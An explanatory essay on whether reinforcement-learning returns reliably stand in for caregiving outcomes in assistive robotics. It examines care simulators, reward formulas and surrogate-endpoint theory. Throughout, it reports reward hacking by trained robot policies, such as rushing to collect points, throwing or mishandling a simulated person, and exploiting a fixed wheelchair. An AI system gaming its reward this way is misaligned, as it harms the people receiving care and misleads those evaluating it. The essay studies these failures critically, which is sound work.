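# Whether reinforcement-learning returns are a valid proxy for caregiving outcomes in assistive robotics

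## Returns, care outcomes and proxies

Physically assistive robots help people by touching them or by handling objects for them. A robot arm fixed to a wheelchair can bring a spoon to the user's mouth, and a wheeled robot with two arms can wipe someone's skin with a cloth or pull a sleeve over their hand. Most of these jobs are activities of daily living, the health professions' term for looking after one's own body, such as eating, bathing, dressing and using the toilet. In *Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2024) reviewed 87 papers on these robots. They cite the World Health Organization's estimate that 1.3 billion people experience significant disability. They found plenty of research on eating, getting around and housework but relatively little on dressing and bathing, although many people need help with both.

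Researchers train some assistive robots with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the sum of those numbers, called the return. A high return does not by itself establish that the robot has cared well for anyone. A proxy is a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of the one that matters to them. The return is a valid proxy for care if the people whom the robot feeds or washes are reliably better off when the return goes up.

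A robot learning by trial and error makes many errors. At first, its policy (the rule that it is learning) moves the arm more or less at random, which would be unsafe for a person being fed with a fork. Akalin and Loutfi (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* that long training sessions also bore and tire people and wear out the robot. Training therefore usually happens in a care simulator, software that models a robot, a person and a care task.

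Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) released *Assistive Gym*, a care simulator that several later ones build on. It has six tasks: scratching an itch, washing an arm in bed, giving a drink, feeding, pulling on the sleeve of a hospital gown, and lifting an arm that hangs off the bed back onto it. They trained each policy over 50,000 attempts of 20 seconds, which would take eleven and a half days without a break with a real person. In simulation, training took from two hours for scratching to about six days for dressing, which was slowest because cloth is slow to simulate. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, run five similar tasks on graphics processors, where the simulation is up to 412 times as fast and a typical training run takes about 20 minutes.

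Researchers still test physical assistance in simulation before a robot goes near anyone. *GenPHRI* (2026), for example, is a system for generating simulated care scenes. But reinforcement learning is one of many ways to control a care robot. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), which concerns adapting care robots to different homes, left learning-based models out of its comparisons because a shortage of data had kept them immature.

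### Reward, return and task success

In Assistive Gym the policy runs ten times a second. It takes in the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the tool, the force on it and the position of the person's head or limbs, and it puts out a small change in each joint angle. After every step the reward function, a formula that the designers wrote beforehand, gives a number for how well the robot is doing. The return adds these rewards up over one attempt:

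G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on to the end of the attempt. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards, and a smaller γ makes later rewards count for less. Because chance makes the return vary between attempts, the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return.

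A hypothetical feeding robot has four pieces of food on its spoon and operates in one-second time steps. At each step, it loses one point for every 10 centimetres between the spoon and the mouth. It gains five points for each piece of food that enters the mouth and loses one for each piece that falls. Real reward functions for feeding have more terms, but some are much like this. Two attempts might go as follows.

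| Second | Careful attempt | Reward | Hurried attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spoon 40 cm away | −4 | Spoon 10 cm away | −1 |
| 2 | Spoon 30 cm away | −3 | At the mouth: two pieces in, two fall | +8 |
| 3 | Spoon 10 cm away | −1 | Spoon stays at the mouth | 0 |
| 4 | At the mouth: three pieces in, one falls | +14 | Spoon stays at the mouth | 0 |
| Return (γ = 1) | | 6 | | 7 |

The hurried attempt has the higher return, 7 to 6, even though it drops half the meal in the person's lap. With γ = 0.9 the gap widens to 6.2 against 2.7, because the hurried attempt delivers food sooner. The penalty for spilling is too small. Using the plain sum, any penalty above two points per piece puts the careful attempt ahead. Somebody has to pick these weights, and no step of the algorithm checks them against what the person eating would have picked. A policy that learned to hurry in this way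 would be a small case of reward hacking, which means gaining a higher return in a way that undermines the real goal.

Partly for this reason, researchers often report task success alongside the return. Task success records whether a single attempt met a set threshold. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) counted feeding as a success if at least 75% of the food reached the mouth, so the careful attempt above just passes and the hurried one fails. Scratching required 25 scratching motions near the itch. Bed bathing required wiping off 30% of the markers spread along one arm, so a "successful" bath can leave most of the arm unwashed. Success is easier to interpret than a return, but it still measures the task and gives little information about the person.

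Returns and care outcomes can diverge a good deal. In Assistive Gym, the Sawyer robot averaged a return of 109.0 for bed bathing with a 24% success rate, while the Baxter robot averaged 108.5 for feeding with an 88% success rate. Each task has its own reward function, so returns can't be compared across tasks, as Erickson and colleagues point out in their virtual-reality work. Returns can't be compared across simulators either. About 100 is a good return for feeding in Assistive Gym, whereas the theoretical maximum for feeding in Assistax is 4,700.

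Comparisons of returns within one task are fairer but still need care. When the same group compared two robots at simulated feeding, the PR2's average return was about a quarter higher than the Jaco's (103 versus 82), but its success rate was only two percentage points higher (77% versus 75%).

### Wellbeing, usability and acceptability

A care outcome is a change that matters to the care recipient or to the caregiver, who may be a relative or a paid worker. The broadest outcome is wellbeing, which means how well the care recipient's life goes, including their comfort, dignity, mood and control over what happens to them.

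ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". This makes usability an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. A feeding arm that is usable for someone who can hold their head steady may be useless to someone with a strong tremor. A return from a simulator is therefore relevant to usability only for people who resemble the simulated person.

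Acceptability is whether the people affected are willing to have the robot's help and to keep having it. Nanavati and colleagues found that people who use feeding robots often want to choose each bite, and that some also want to decide when it comes. A robot that makes both decisions could therefore be unwelcome even if it delivers every bite.

An assistive robot can do well on one care outcome and badly on another. *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (2021) relays comments from users of assistive robot arms that their morning routine in the kitchen and bathroom takes several hours. An able-bodied person takes less than one. The comments are anecdotal, but if they are close to typical, the arms score very poorly on efficiency, which is part of usability. Yet these users are doing for themselves what somebody else would otherwise do for them, and that independence may well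 be worth a slow morning. Another person might find the same hours exhausting and ask for the caregiver back. Rating the quality of the help with a single number requires weighting time against independence, and different people would choose different weights.

### From a return to a better life

A claim that a high return means better care runs through five steps:

1. The policy earns a high return in simulation.
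2. It succeeds at the task with a simulated person.
3. It succeeds with a real person.
4. That person accepts the help.
5. The help does lasting good.

The proxy can fail at any step between return and care outcome. In the hurried spoon example, it fails at the first step, because the robot earns a high return without succeeding at the task. It can also fail when a real person replaces the simulated one. Akalin and Loutfi note that simulating a person properly would require a predictive model of human behaviour, including social norms. Care simulators have nothing close to that. In Assistive Gym's basic set-up, the simulated person tries to hold still. In Assistax, the simulated person moves, but its policy is trained on the same rewards as the robot's, so it can't represent someone who objects to a robot that scores well. Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge that partners trained this way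 do not capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

In a study by Erickson and colleagues, eight people interacted with virtual robots through a headset. The success rate of the Jaco arm's original bed-bathing policy dropped from 28% in simulation to zero with these participants.

Even when a robot succeeds with a real person, acceptance depends on things outside the task. Nanavati and colleagues mention that voice commands may not work well in social settings, so someone who likes using a feeding robot at lunch alone could find it embarrassing at dinner with friends. Lasting benefits are even further removed from the return, because an attempt in Assistive Gym ends after 20 seconds and the return only sums rewards up to that point. It doesn't reflect whether the person eats better over the next month, or whether a daughter who used to do the feeding gets some rest, unless the designers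 add a proxy for these outcomes to the reward.

Imperfect links also compound. Suppose each of the five steps can be measured, and each measure correlates with the next at 0.7, which is strong by the standards of most research on people. If the influence runs only along the chain, the return correlates with lasting benefit at 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Without that assumption, even two correlations of 0.7 in a row are compatible with a correlation slightly below zero between the two ends. Good evidence for each link would therefore not establish the whole chain, and researchers would still have to compare returns with benefits directly.

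### Three uses of a return

How much validity a return needs depends on what people do with it.

A return needs the least validity as a proxy for care when it is used only as a training signal. Many reward functions for feeding robots include points for bringing the spoon closer to the mouth, because an arm that moves at random would hardly ever deliver any food, and the algorithm would have almost nothing to learn from. Bringing the spoon closer has no value in itself, so a return full of such terms may describe good care badly and still produce a good policy. It is sensible to check the trained robot's behavior with a measure other than the return.

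Using returns to choose between policies is more demanding, because the returns must rank the candidates correctly. Erickson and colleagues trained each Assistive Gym policy three times from different random starting points and kept the one with the highest average reward over its last 360 attempts. Hinckeldey and colleagues searched 168 combinations of settings for each pairing of algorithm and task and kept the best performer. A policy with a return of 200 need not be twice as good as one with a return of 100, but it does have to be better in the eyes of the people receiving care. Ranking is easy when one candidate feeds the person and another fails to. Several competent candidates have similar returns, so a debatable weight in the reward function, like the one on spilling, can decide which ranks first. Picking the top scorer out of many also favours any policy that happens to exploit a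 flaw in the reward function.

Using a return as evidence of benefit is the most demanding use, because a difference in return would have to correspond to a difference of roughly known size in wellbeing, usability or acceptability among real people. Akalin and Loutfi sort evaluations of learning robots into those that examine the algorithm, the user's experience, or both. A return on its own falls in the first category.

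Researchers can easily treat a higher return as better care. Erickson and colleagues wrote that robots could "provide better assistance and achieve a higher reward" when the simulated person moved to help them. They also had success rates to support this. Across five tasks, the best-scoring robot's success rate was on average 30.4 percentage points higher than with a person who held still, and the best return rose in all five. For bed bathing, the best return rose from 109.0 to 193.6 and success from 24% to 81%. These results are decent evidence that the return can track success with a simulated person, but they are not evidence about comfort, dignity or whether people would want the robot to bathe them again.

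Nanavati and colleagues ask researchers who use objective metrics to justify why those metrics align with what users prefer. They observe that researchers often assume this alignment, and that earlier studies have found cases where it does not hold. People with disabilities are best placed to judge it, but half of the 87 papers in the review had no participants with disabilities. This was true even though the first round of screening had already removed 337 papers that lacked a user study.

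## What care simulators reward and how the trained robots behave

Some designers of care simulators have tried to write the care recipient's preferences into the reward function. In Assistive Gym, Erickson and colleagues calculate two rewards at every step and add them together. The task reward is for getting on with the job. In feeding, for instance, the robot gains points for bringing the spoon closer to the mouth and for putting food into it. The other part, which they call the human preference reward, is for doing the job in a way that the person would like. It consists entirely of penalties, so the most it can ever be is zero:

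reward = task reward − (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + w₇C₇)

Each C is the amount of one kind of unwelcome behaviour during the step, and each w is its weight. Some penalties apply only to some tasks. For example, the penalty for spilling food does not apply to bed bathing.

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fast movement of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force on the person away from the place that needs help | 0.01 |
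| Force above 10 newtons near that place | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at speed | 1 |
| Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a litre of water. Erickson and colleagues offer these preference weights as a baseline for all six tasks. They report no survey or experiment to support them, so "human preference" here means what the researchers assumed a person would prefer.

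### The price of a spill

The weights determine how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others. Suppose that each particle of food landing on the person adds one unit to the spill penalty, and each newton of force adds one unit to the force penalty. A spilled particle then lowers the reward by 1 point, and pressing on the person in the wrong place lowers it by 0.01 points per newton per step. Pressing with 100 newtons for one step, a tenth of a second, therefore lowers the reward as much as spilling one particle. Near the mouth the weight is higher, and the equivalent force is 20 newtons if the penalty covers the whole force, or 30 if it covers only the part above 10.

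*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses published measurements that put the onset of pain at 100 newtons for the forearm muscles and 60 for the abdominal muscles. On the assumptions above, a jab just strong enough to hurt someone's forearm carries the same penalty as one particle of spilled food, though most people would probably prefer the spill. The force penalty also grows in proportion to time, so a 1-newton touch lasting ten seconds is penalized as much as the jab, although the person might hardly notice it.

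The speed penalty has an odder flaw, because its total depends on how far the hand travels and not on how fast. Assistive Gym's developer tutorial, *Creating a New Assistive Environment* (2021), contains an example in which an arm reaches towards a person's mouth. At each step the robot loses one point for every metre between its hand and the mouth, plus the preference penalties. If the hand has 40 centimetres to go, and we ignore the time it needs to speed up and slow down, the trip takes ten steps at 0.4 metres per second. The speed penalty is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 points per step, or 1 point in all. At 0.8 metres per second the penalty doubles to 0.2 points per step, but the trip takes only five steps, so the total is again 1 point.

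The distance term does favour the fast approach by one point, because the slow approach loses 1.8 points by the time it arrives and the fast one loses 0.8. A designer who wanted a slow robot could penalise the square of the speed. The slow approach would then lose 0.4 points to that penalty and the fast one 0.8, but at this weight the 0.4-point difference is too small to offset the fast approach's one-point lead.

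The tutorial's program calculates the total force on the person but doesn't use it in the test for success. The test is supposed to check only whether the hand is within 3 centimetres of the mouth, but the printed code compares the negative of the distance with the threshold, so every attempt passes. This error is in a teaching example and doesn't affect the six published tasks, but nobody would notice this kind of mistake by looking at a success rate.

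Other harms can't occur in the simulation. When a neural network trained on human movement data classifies the simulated arm as bent too far, Assistive Gym returns the arm to its last valid position, so a policy can't learn what happens when a robot forces somebody's elbow. Robots could in principle cause this harm. He and colleagues measured how close a simulated care recipient's joints came to their limits when robots pushed on the forearm, and the median push reached the limit for all three control systems they tested.

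### Return and success in Assistive Gym

Even if the formula is flawed, the return might still track task success closely enough to be useful. Erickson and colleagues ran each trained policy for 100 further attempts. They reported the average return for every robot, but the success rate only for the robot with the highest return. The table shows results for these highest-return robots, first with a simulated person who tried to hold still and then with one who moved to help.

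| Task | Return, person still | Success | Return, person moving | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 280.8 (Jaco) | 54% | 443.2 (Jaco) | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 109.0 (Sawyer) | 24% | 193.6 (Jaco) | 81% |
| Feeding | 108.5 (Baxter) | 88% | 122.8 (PR2) | 99% |
| Drinking | 436.0 (Sawyer) | 72% | 493.4 (PR2) | 79% |
| Dressing | 11.5 (PR2) | 26% | 56.9 (Sawyer) | 89% |
| Lifting an arm | −162.4 (PR2) | 8% | Not tested | |

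The returns in a column can't be meaningfully compared across tasks, as the near-equal returns for feeding and bathing showed earlier. A return has no natural zero or unit. Every attempt lasts 200 steps, so adding one point to each step's reward would raise every undiscounted return by 200 without changing the best policy. Doubling all the rewards would double the returns and also leave the best policy the same. The tasks also reward different things. A bathing robot earns points for wiping along the arm even if it never cleans enough of it to count as a success, while a feeding robot has a few particles of food to deliver or drop.

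Reading across a row is more encouraging, since return and success rose together, but the size of the rise in return is a poor measure of how much success improved. Each extra percentage point of success went with about 0.7 points of return in dressing and 11.6 in scratching. A 50-point rise in return could therefore mean that the robot had become far better or only slightly better, depending on the task.

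The rows are also weaker evidence than they appear, because scratching is the only task in which the same robot did best both times. The other four comparisons mix a change in the person with a change of robot. Of the 20 pairings of robot and task, four had a lower return when the person moved, including Baxter's scratching, where the return fell from 225.4 to 83.3. Erickson and colleagues give success rates only for the best robots, so the table doesn't show whether Baxter's success rate also fell, or whether ranking robots by return would put them in the same order as ranking them by success.

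The arm-lifting task offers some support for the preference reward. The policies often lifted the person's arm with the thin edge of the tool, which would be painful, and the pressure penalty drove their returns far below zero. The low returns in this task reflected bad care, and a success rate alone would not have shown what was wrong.

### From one-line rewards to simulated emotions

Later simulators have not all kept even this much of the person in the reward. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *RCareWorld*, consulted occupational therapists, caregivers and care recipients when they built their simulator. They used clinical data to model six care recipients, each with their own strength and range of movement, and therapists helped to design the tasks. The rewards, by contrast, fit on one line each:

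- For dressing, and for lifting an arm back onto a wheelchair, the reward is minus the distance to a target.
- For toileting, it is the angle to which the robot has raised the toilet lid.
- For feeding, it is 0 if the food has fallen off the spoon, 1 while the food is on the spoon, and 2 when the spoon is also near the mouth.
- For bathing, it is minus the distance to the elbow and minus the force of the robot's hand.

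The trained policies succeeded in 93% of attempts at dressing, 65% at lifting the arm, 83% at toileting, 92% at feeding and 99% at bathing. These rates are high, but the goals are modest. Feeding, for example, counts as a success when the food arrives near the mouth, even if the person doesn't eat it. The arm-lifting task simulates a person with a spinal cord injury high in the neck. A real person with this injury might not feel a robot gripping too hard, and the task's reward has no force term to compensate for that. The bathing reward gives its distance and force terms a weight of one each, so how gently the robot washes depends on the units the program uses to measure them.

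Before testing a bathing policy on a real person, Ye and colleagues trained it with the range of force that person found comfortable, from 0 to 20 newtons. It worked in four of five attempts. One person is a tiny sample, but this is a rare case of a care recipient setting part of the standard.

A reward function can also take feelings into account. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to help people with dementia through tasks such as picking items on a shopping list. At each moment, the robot chooses between offering no help, encouraging the person, giving a hint and giving an instruction. It doesn't touch anyone. Four yes-or-no variables describe the simulated person at each moment: forgetful, confused, angry and disengaged.

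The robot gains 50 points when the person completes a small step of the task and 20 more for the whole task. It loses 5 points for each moment of anger and 1 each for forgetfulness, confusion and disengagement. It also loses 1 point each for repeated tries and passing time, and 10 for giving up on a step. To protect the person's independence, Yuan and colleagues also subtract 5 points if the person completes a step after an instruction, 3 after a hint and 1 after encouragement. They chose these numbers themselves, based on how serious they judged each item to be.

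This reward is much closer to wellbeing than one based on the distance between a sponge and an elbow. The trained policies averaged a return of about 140, compared with about 70 for a robot that picked its responses at random. But the improvement depends on a model of dementia that the researchers also wrote. In that model, an angry person stays angry until the robot offers encouragement, which leaves them angry only 5% of the time. The robot learned to encourage angry people, which was almost inevitable under those rules. The simulated person can complete a step only when free of all four troubles, so the model cannot represent someone who finishes the shopping list but is furious about how the robot treated them, which is the case where a task-based return would be high despite poor wellbeing.

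The policy with the highest return (144.3) gives a hint even when the person is calm, attentive and not at all confused. Its designers presumably did not intend this, since their stated principle was to give the least help that works. In the model, a person who is fine and gets no help has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful at the next moment, and the same chance of becoming confused. A hint cuts both chances to zero and deducts at most 3 points, so interrupting people who are doing well increases the return. Some people with dementia may welcome the prompts, while others may find them patronising. Yuan and colleagues judged the simulated conversations reasonable based on their own background in dementia care, and left evaluation by outside experts and people with Alzheimer's disease for later.

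### Counting force for and against the robot

In *RCareWorld*'s bathing task and in Assistive Gym, force on the person lowers the reward. But nobody can help a weak person off the floor without pulling or pushing. Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained two simulated people together, a supporter and a recipient with weakened joints, to copy recordings of one person helping another. Learning maximises the sum of their two rewards:

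return = Σ γᵗ (supporter's reward + recipient's reward)

The recipient's own reward mostly measures how closely the recipient's body follows the recording, with further terms for power use and stability. It contains nothing about whether the recipient likes what is happening. Because the supporter's and recipient's rewards are added together, a supporter who copies the recording very well can offset a low reward for the recipient.

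When the supporter's hands come near the recipient's upper body, Shibata and colleagues stop rewarding the hands for matching the recording and reward contact instead. Each finger joint adds more to the reward as its force rises to a threshold, then adds a constant amount, so the contact term neither rewards nor penalises pressing harder than that. A firm grip can therefore raise the return in this simulator and lower it in Assistive Gym. Both choices are defensible for their tasks, which is a good reason not to treat force, or a return that includes it, as a general measure of care.

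He and colleagues built a benchmark for simulated bathing that uses force limits to test finished control systems, not to reward them during training. None of the three systems they tested had learned from a care reward. They gave the simulated person soft tissue, adjusted its response to match pushes on a medical manikin, and ran each system 140 times on touching, scrubbing and pushing tasks. They then counted how many of the successes had also touched the right part of the body without exceeding a force limit.

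The best system, in which a language model chose among scripted movements, completed 102 of its 140 attempts (72.9%), but only 79 (56.4%) also passed the force check. The force limits were cautious, at 35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen, or 35% of the force at which pain begins. With limits set at the pain threshold, only one completed attempt would have failed the check, for a pass rate of 72.1%. The size of the gap between finishing the task and finishing it safely therefore depends on the safety margin the researchers chose.

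Gentleness alone was no better as a guide to care, because a robot that barely touches a person can be safe without washing them. VoxPoser, a system that plans movements from a map of good and bad places around the person, had a median peak force of 1.46 newtons, against 19.48 for the scripted system. But it completed only 27.9% of its attempts, and about two-thirds of its failures involved too little progress. He and colleagues add that their scores describe physical contact and are not clinically validated measures of care.

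### Lifting a person from bed to wheelchair

The most alarming behaviour comes from *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), a study that used reinforcement learning to train a humanoid robot to lift a simulated person from a bed into a wheelchair. The study also included a conventionally trained baseline, which earned reward for bringing both hands to the person and for reducing the distance between the person and the chair.

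With the wheelchair further away and an obstacle in between, the baseline was trained five times from different random starting points. One policy carried the person upside down by the ankles. Two threw the person overhead and behind the robot. A fourth came closer to succeeding but flipped the person through a full turn on the way, and only the fifth completed the task. With a nearby wheelchair, baseline policies typically threw the person, dropped them from one hand into the other, or lifted them by the head or a single thigh.

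A distance reward doesn't penalise any of this, because a person flying towards a wheelchair is getting closer to it. But that doesn't mean throwing earned a high return. Miller and colleagues report returns averaged over the five runs, so the returns of the throwing policies can't be compared with that of the one policy that succeeded. A learning algorithm can also keep throwing when a careful lift would score more, if every small change to the throw lowers the return. The results show that the reward failed to steer the robot away from dangerous behaviour, but they don't prove that dangerous behaviour earned a higher return than safe behaviour.

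Miller and colleagues made three changes. First, they matched eight points on the robot's body to points on the person's, such as a hand to the left shoulder and an arm to the right thigh. They gave the policy the distance between each pair as an input and rewarded it for reducing that distance. This encouraged the robot to use its arms and chest as well as its hands. They chose pairs they thought would make the lift more comfortable.

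Second, they multiplied the reward for moving the person by a number between 0 and 1:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/k))

Here d is the largest distance, in metres, between the robot's hands and lower arms and their matching points on the person, and k sets how sharply σ changes with d. When the robot holds the person close, σ is near 1, so progress towards the chair earns points. Once the person is well out of the robot's arms, σ drops towards 0, so a throw earns almost nothing. Third, they drew a rough path from bed to chair that curved around obstacles, and rewarded the robot for moving the person along it. With all three changes, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every run.

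The baseline lacked all of these and also sensed less, so the throwing can't be attributed to the plain distance reward alone. Still, the added guidance made up only about 5–10% of the total return, so a difference that matters greatly to the person the robot is holding may change the score only slightly.

The study contains one clear case of reward hacking. Miller and colleagues first rewarded the robot at every step for how precisely it had placed the person in the chair. It learned to rush, because an early, sloppy placement collected points for longer. In a hypothetical attempt of 300 steps, a careful robot that seats the person with a precision of 0.9 for the last 60 steps collects 54 points, while a hasty one that reaches only 0.6, but for the last 150 steps, collects 90. The researchers fixed this by rewarding the change in precision from one step to the next. These changes add up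 to the final precision minus the starting precision, so if both robots start from zero, the careful one scores 0.9 and the hasty one 0.6.

A drawback of the new precision term is that it has the same value however the robot moves the person to the chair, so only the other reward terms can discourage rough or undignified handling.

Some policies also exploited the fact that the simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor. While lowering the person, they pushed against it hard enough to tip over a real chair. Miller and colleagues prevented this by making the simulated chair slightly bulkier, so that the robot learned to keep clear of it.

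Miller and colleagues then played back the robot's simulated movements on a real humanoid, at a third of the original speed. It lifted a medical mannequin out of a hospital bed and into a wheelchair, with no human help during the transfer. This worked for two positions of the chair. The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall, weighed 15 kilograms, and had its wrists and knees loosely tied together. The robot did not react to what the mannequin did, and the same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Miller and colleagues give no success rate and describe the test as a demonstration that the movement is physically possible. Holding a 50-kilogram person would require considerably stronger shoulder motors than this robot has.

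### Simulated people who move differently

In most simulators the person behaves as the designers arranged, and a policy can do well by relying on that behavior. A person simulated as a mannequin, for example, never flinches or tries to help. The moving person in Assistive Gym, like the one in Assistax, learned from the same reward as the robot. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024) objects to this because a real robot can't fully know what the person wants. The robot may be rewarded for delivering food, while the person also cares how fast and how forcefully it arrives.

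Shibata and colleagues give an example of how a good score with one simulated person can mislead. For bed and chair care, they compared their full method with a version that had no reward for contact. Success meant that both bodies stayed within half a metre of the recorded movement.

| Recipient | Full method | Without contact reward |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 85.8% | 97.7% |
| 50% heavier | 67.8% | 56.4% |
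| Half the hip strength | 73.2% | 27.7% |

The version without the contact reward did better on the usual test and followed the recordings more accurately, but it failed nearly three times out of four when the recipient's hips were half as strong. This is probably because it had learned to copy the supporter's movements without giving much support, and the recipient in training was just strong enough to manage. Care recipients do get weaker, sometimes within a day, so testing with a weaker recipient is realistic.

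Designers can prepare a policy for some surprises by simulating them during training. Miller and colleagues trained one version of their robot while random forces of 300 to 500 newtons struck the simulated person's chest, to imitate spasms. The robot responded by wrapping a hand over the person's shoulder and holding them closer to its body. This probably made the lift more secure, but the reward had no term for whether being held that tightly is tolerable.

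Testing one change at a time will miss changes that nobody thought of. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) searches for failures automatically by training simulated people to make the robot fail. A simulated person who can move in any way could probably defeat most policies by thrashing about, but a designer would learn little from that about ordinary use. The paper therefore trains the simulated person both to lower the robot's reward and to move like a human, according to a second model.

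Varying the balance between these goals produces a curve that the researchers call the natural-adversarial frontier. It shows the worst performance the search could provoke at each degree of naturalness. A policy may be good enough if it fails only when the person moves bizarrely, but not if it fails when they turn their head normally. On an Assistive Gym task, the method found failures that were hard to find by hand, and the researchers found evidence that the curve helps to predict how a policy performs with real users. An average return measures performance only with the simulated people, so it doesn't show how quickly performance worsens with anyone else.

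### What the reward functions leave out

The table compares the five reward functions and the one benchmark on matters that a person receiving intimate care would be likely to raise.

| Work | What changes the score | Pain | Consent, choice, stopping and dignity | Who set the weights or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erickson and colleagues | Task progress, speed, force, pressure, spills | Indirectly, through force and pressure | Nothing | The researchers |
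| Ye and colleagues | Distance to a target, angle of a lid or door handle, food on the spoon | Indirectly, through force, in bathing only | Nothing | The researchers, plus one person's comfortable range of force |
| Yuan and colleagues | Completed steps, time, four mental states, amount of help | Not relevant, as the robot only talks | A small bonus for independence | The researchers |
| Shibata and colleagues | Match to recorded movements, contact, power, stability | Reward for force levels off at a threshold | Nothing | The researchers |
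| Miller and colleagues | Closeness to the person, path, placement, the robot's balance | Nothing | Nothing | The researchers |
| He and colleagues (benchmark) | Completion, part of the body, force, joint limits, smoothness | A fraction of published pain thresholds | Nothing | The researchers, using published pain data |

Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. Physics simulations already calculate force and pressure, so a designer can replace an arbitrary weight with a limit based on measurements of pain, as He and colleagues did. Designers could also base the weights on care recipients' preferences, for example by fitting a reward function to the recipients' choices between examples of the robot's behaviour. Dignity is harder to include because it depends on things these simulators don't represent, such as who else is in the room and whether the person is covered.

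A reward term for respecting refusals is useless unless the simulated person can refuse, and in these simulators they can't. The closest example is a simulated conversation in the dementia study, where the person protests, "I already did it!", and calls the exercise annoying. The robot classes this as anger, offers encouragement and steers the person back to the task. The person has no way to stop, and can get out of a step without completing it only by failing it five times, after which the robot moves on to the next one.

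## Theory: when pursuing a proxy serves the real goal

Every reward function leaves something out, so the gaps in the care simulators' rewards do not by themselves make the returns useless. A thermometer measures only one aspect of a patient's health, but nurses still learn a lot from it. Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have studied when an incomplete measure can be trusted, and reinforcement-learning researchers have more recently proved theorems about this question.

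### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

A trial can take many years to show whether a treatment helps patients live longer. Researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement they can take sooner that stands in for the outcome patients care about. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) gives the example of AIDS trials, in which the amount of virus in the blood has stood in for survival. In care robotics, a return is a similarly quick stand-in for benefits that might take months to appear.

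The best-known failure of a surrogate concerns heart drugs. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, a heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which sometimes lead to a fatal loss of rhythm. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), the trial assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. The investigators stopped it after an average follow-up of ten months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

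*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, which were the surrogate, but also provoked fatal rhythm disturbances. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992, again with more deaths in the treated group. Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though the two are positively associated. A bathing robot could do the same if it raised its return by wiping more of the arm while leaning on a sore shoulder.

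An average can also conceal harm to some people. For example, a new feeding policy could help most users but hurt those with a tremor. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that calculates bounds on how many individuals might be worse off even when the surrogate result is favourable.

CAST is a reason to test each surrogate, and each reward function, against the outcome, but it does not show that surrogates always fail. The 2026 review of flecainide criticizes doctors for extending the result of CAST to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

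### Prentice's criteria applied to a care robot

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that, for a surrogate to be valid, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome (*Informed decision‐making*). Researchers usually check this with four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* sets out for a multiple sclerosis drug. The table applies them to a hypothetical trial that randomly assigns people to an old or a new feeding policy.

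| Condition in a drug trial | Condition in a trial of two care policies |
|---|---|
| The drug improves the outcome | People have better wellbeing under the new policy |
| The drug improves the surrogate | The robot earns a higher return under the new policy |
| Surrogate and outcome are correlated | People with whom the robot earns a higher return have better wellbeing |
| After adjusting for the surrogate, the drug has no remaining effect on the outcome | Among people with equal returns, wellbeing is the same under both policies |

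The last condition is the hardest to meet because the return has to capture everything about the policy that affects the person. Assistive Gym's weights can penalise a spill and a painful jab equally, so a new policy that replaced spills with jabs would violate the condition by causing more pain for the same return. Researchers usually check the condition by testing whether the policy has a statistically significant effect on the person after accounting for the return, but a small study can pass because it has too few people to detect one.

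Meeting all four conditions exactly does not prove that raising the return improves wellbeing. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the conditions ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose that in a bathing study the return equals the person's strength, scored from 0 to 100, because strong people hold their arm up. A new policy wipes more skin and adds 10 to the return. Comfort equals a tenth of the person's strength, and it rises by 1 under the new policy only because the researchers also switched to a warm cloth. Comfort is now exactly a tenth of the return for every person under both policies, so all four conditions hold. But a third policy that wiped more skin with a cold cloth would raise the return by 10 without improving comfort.

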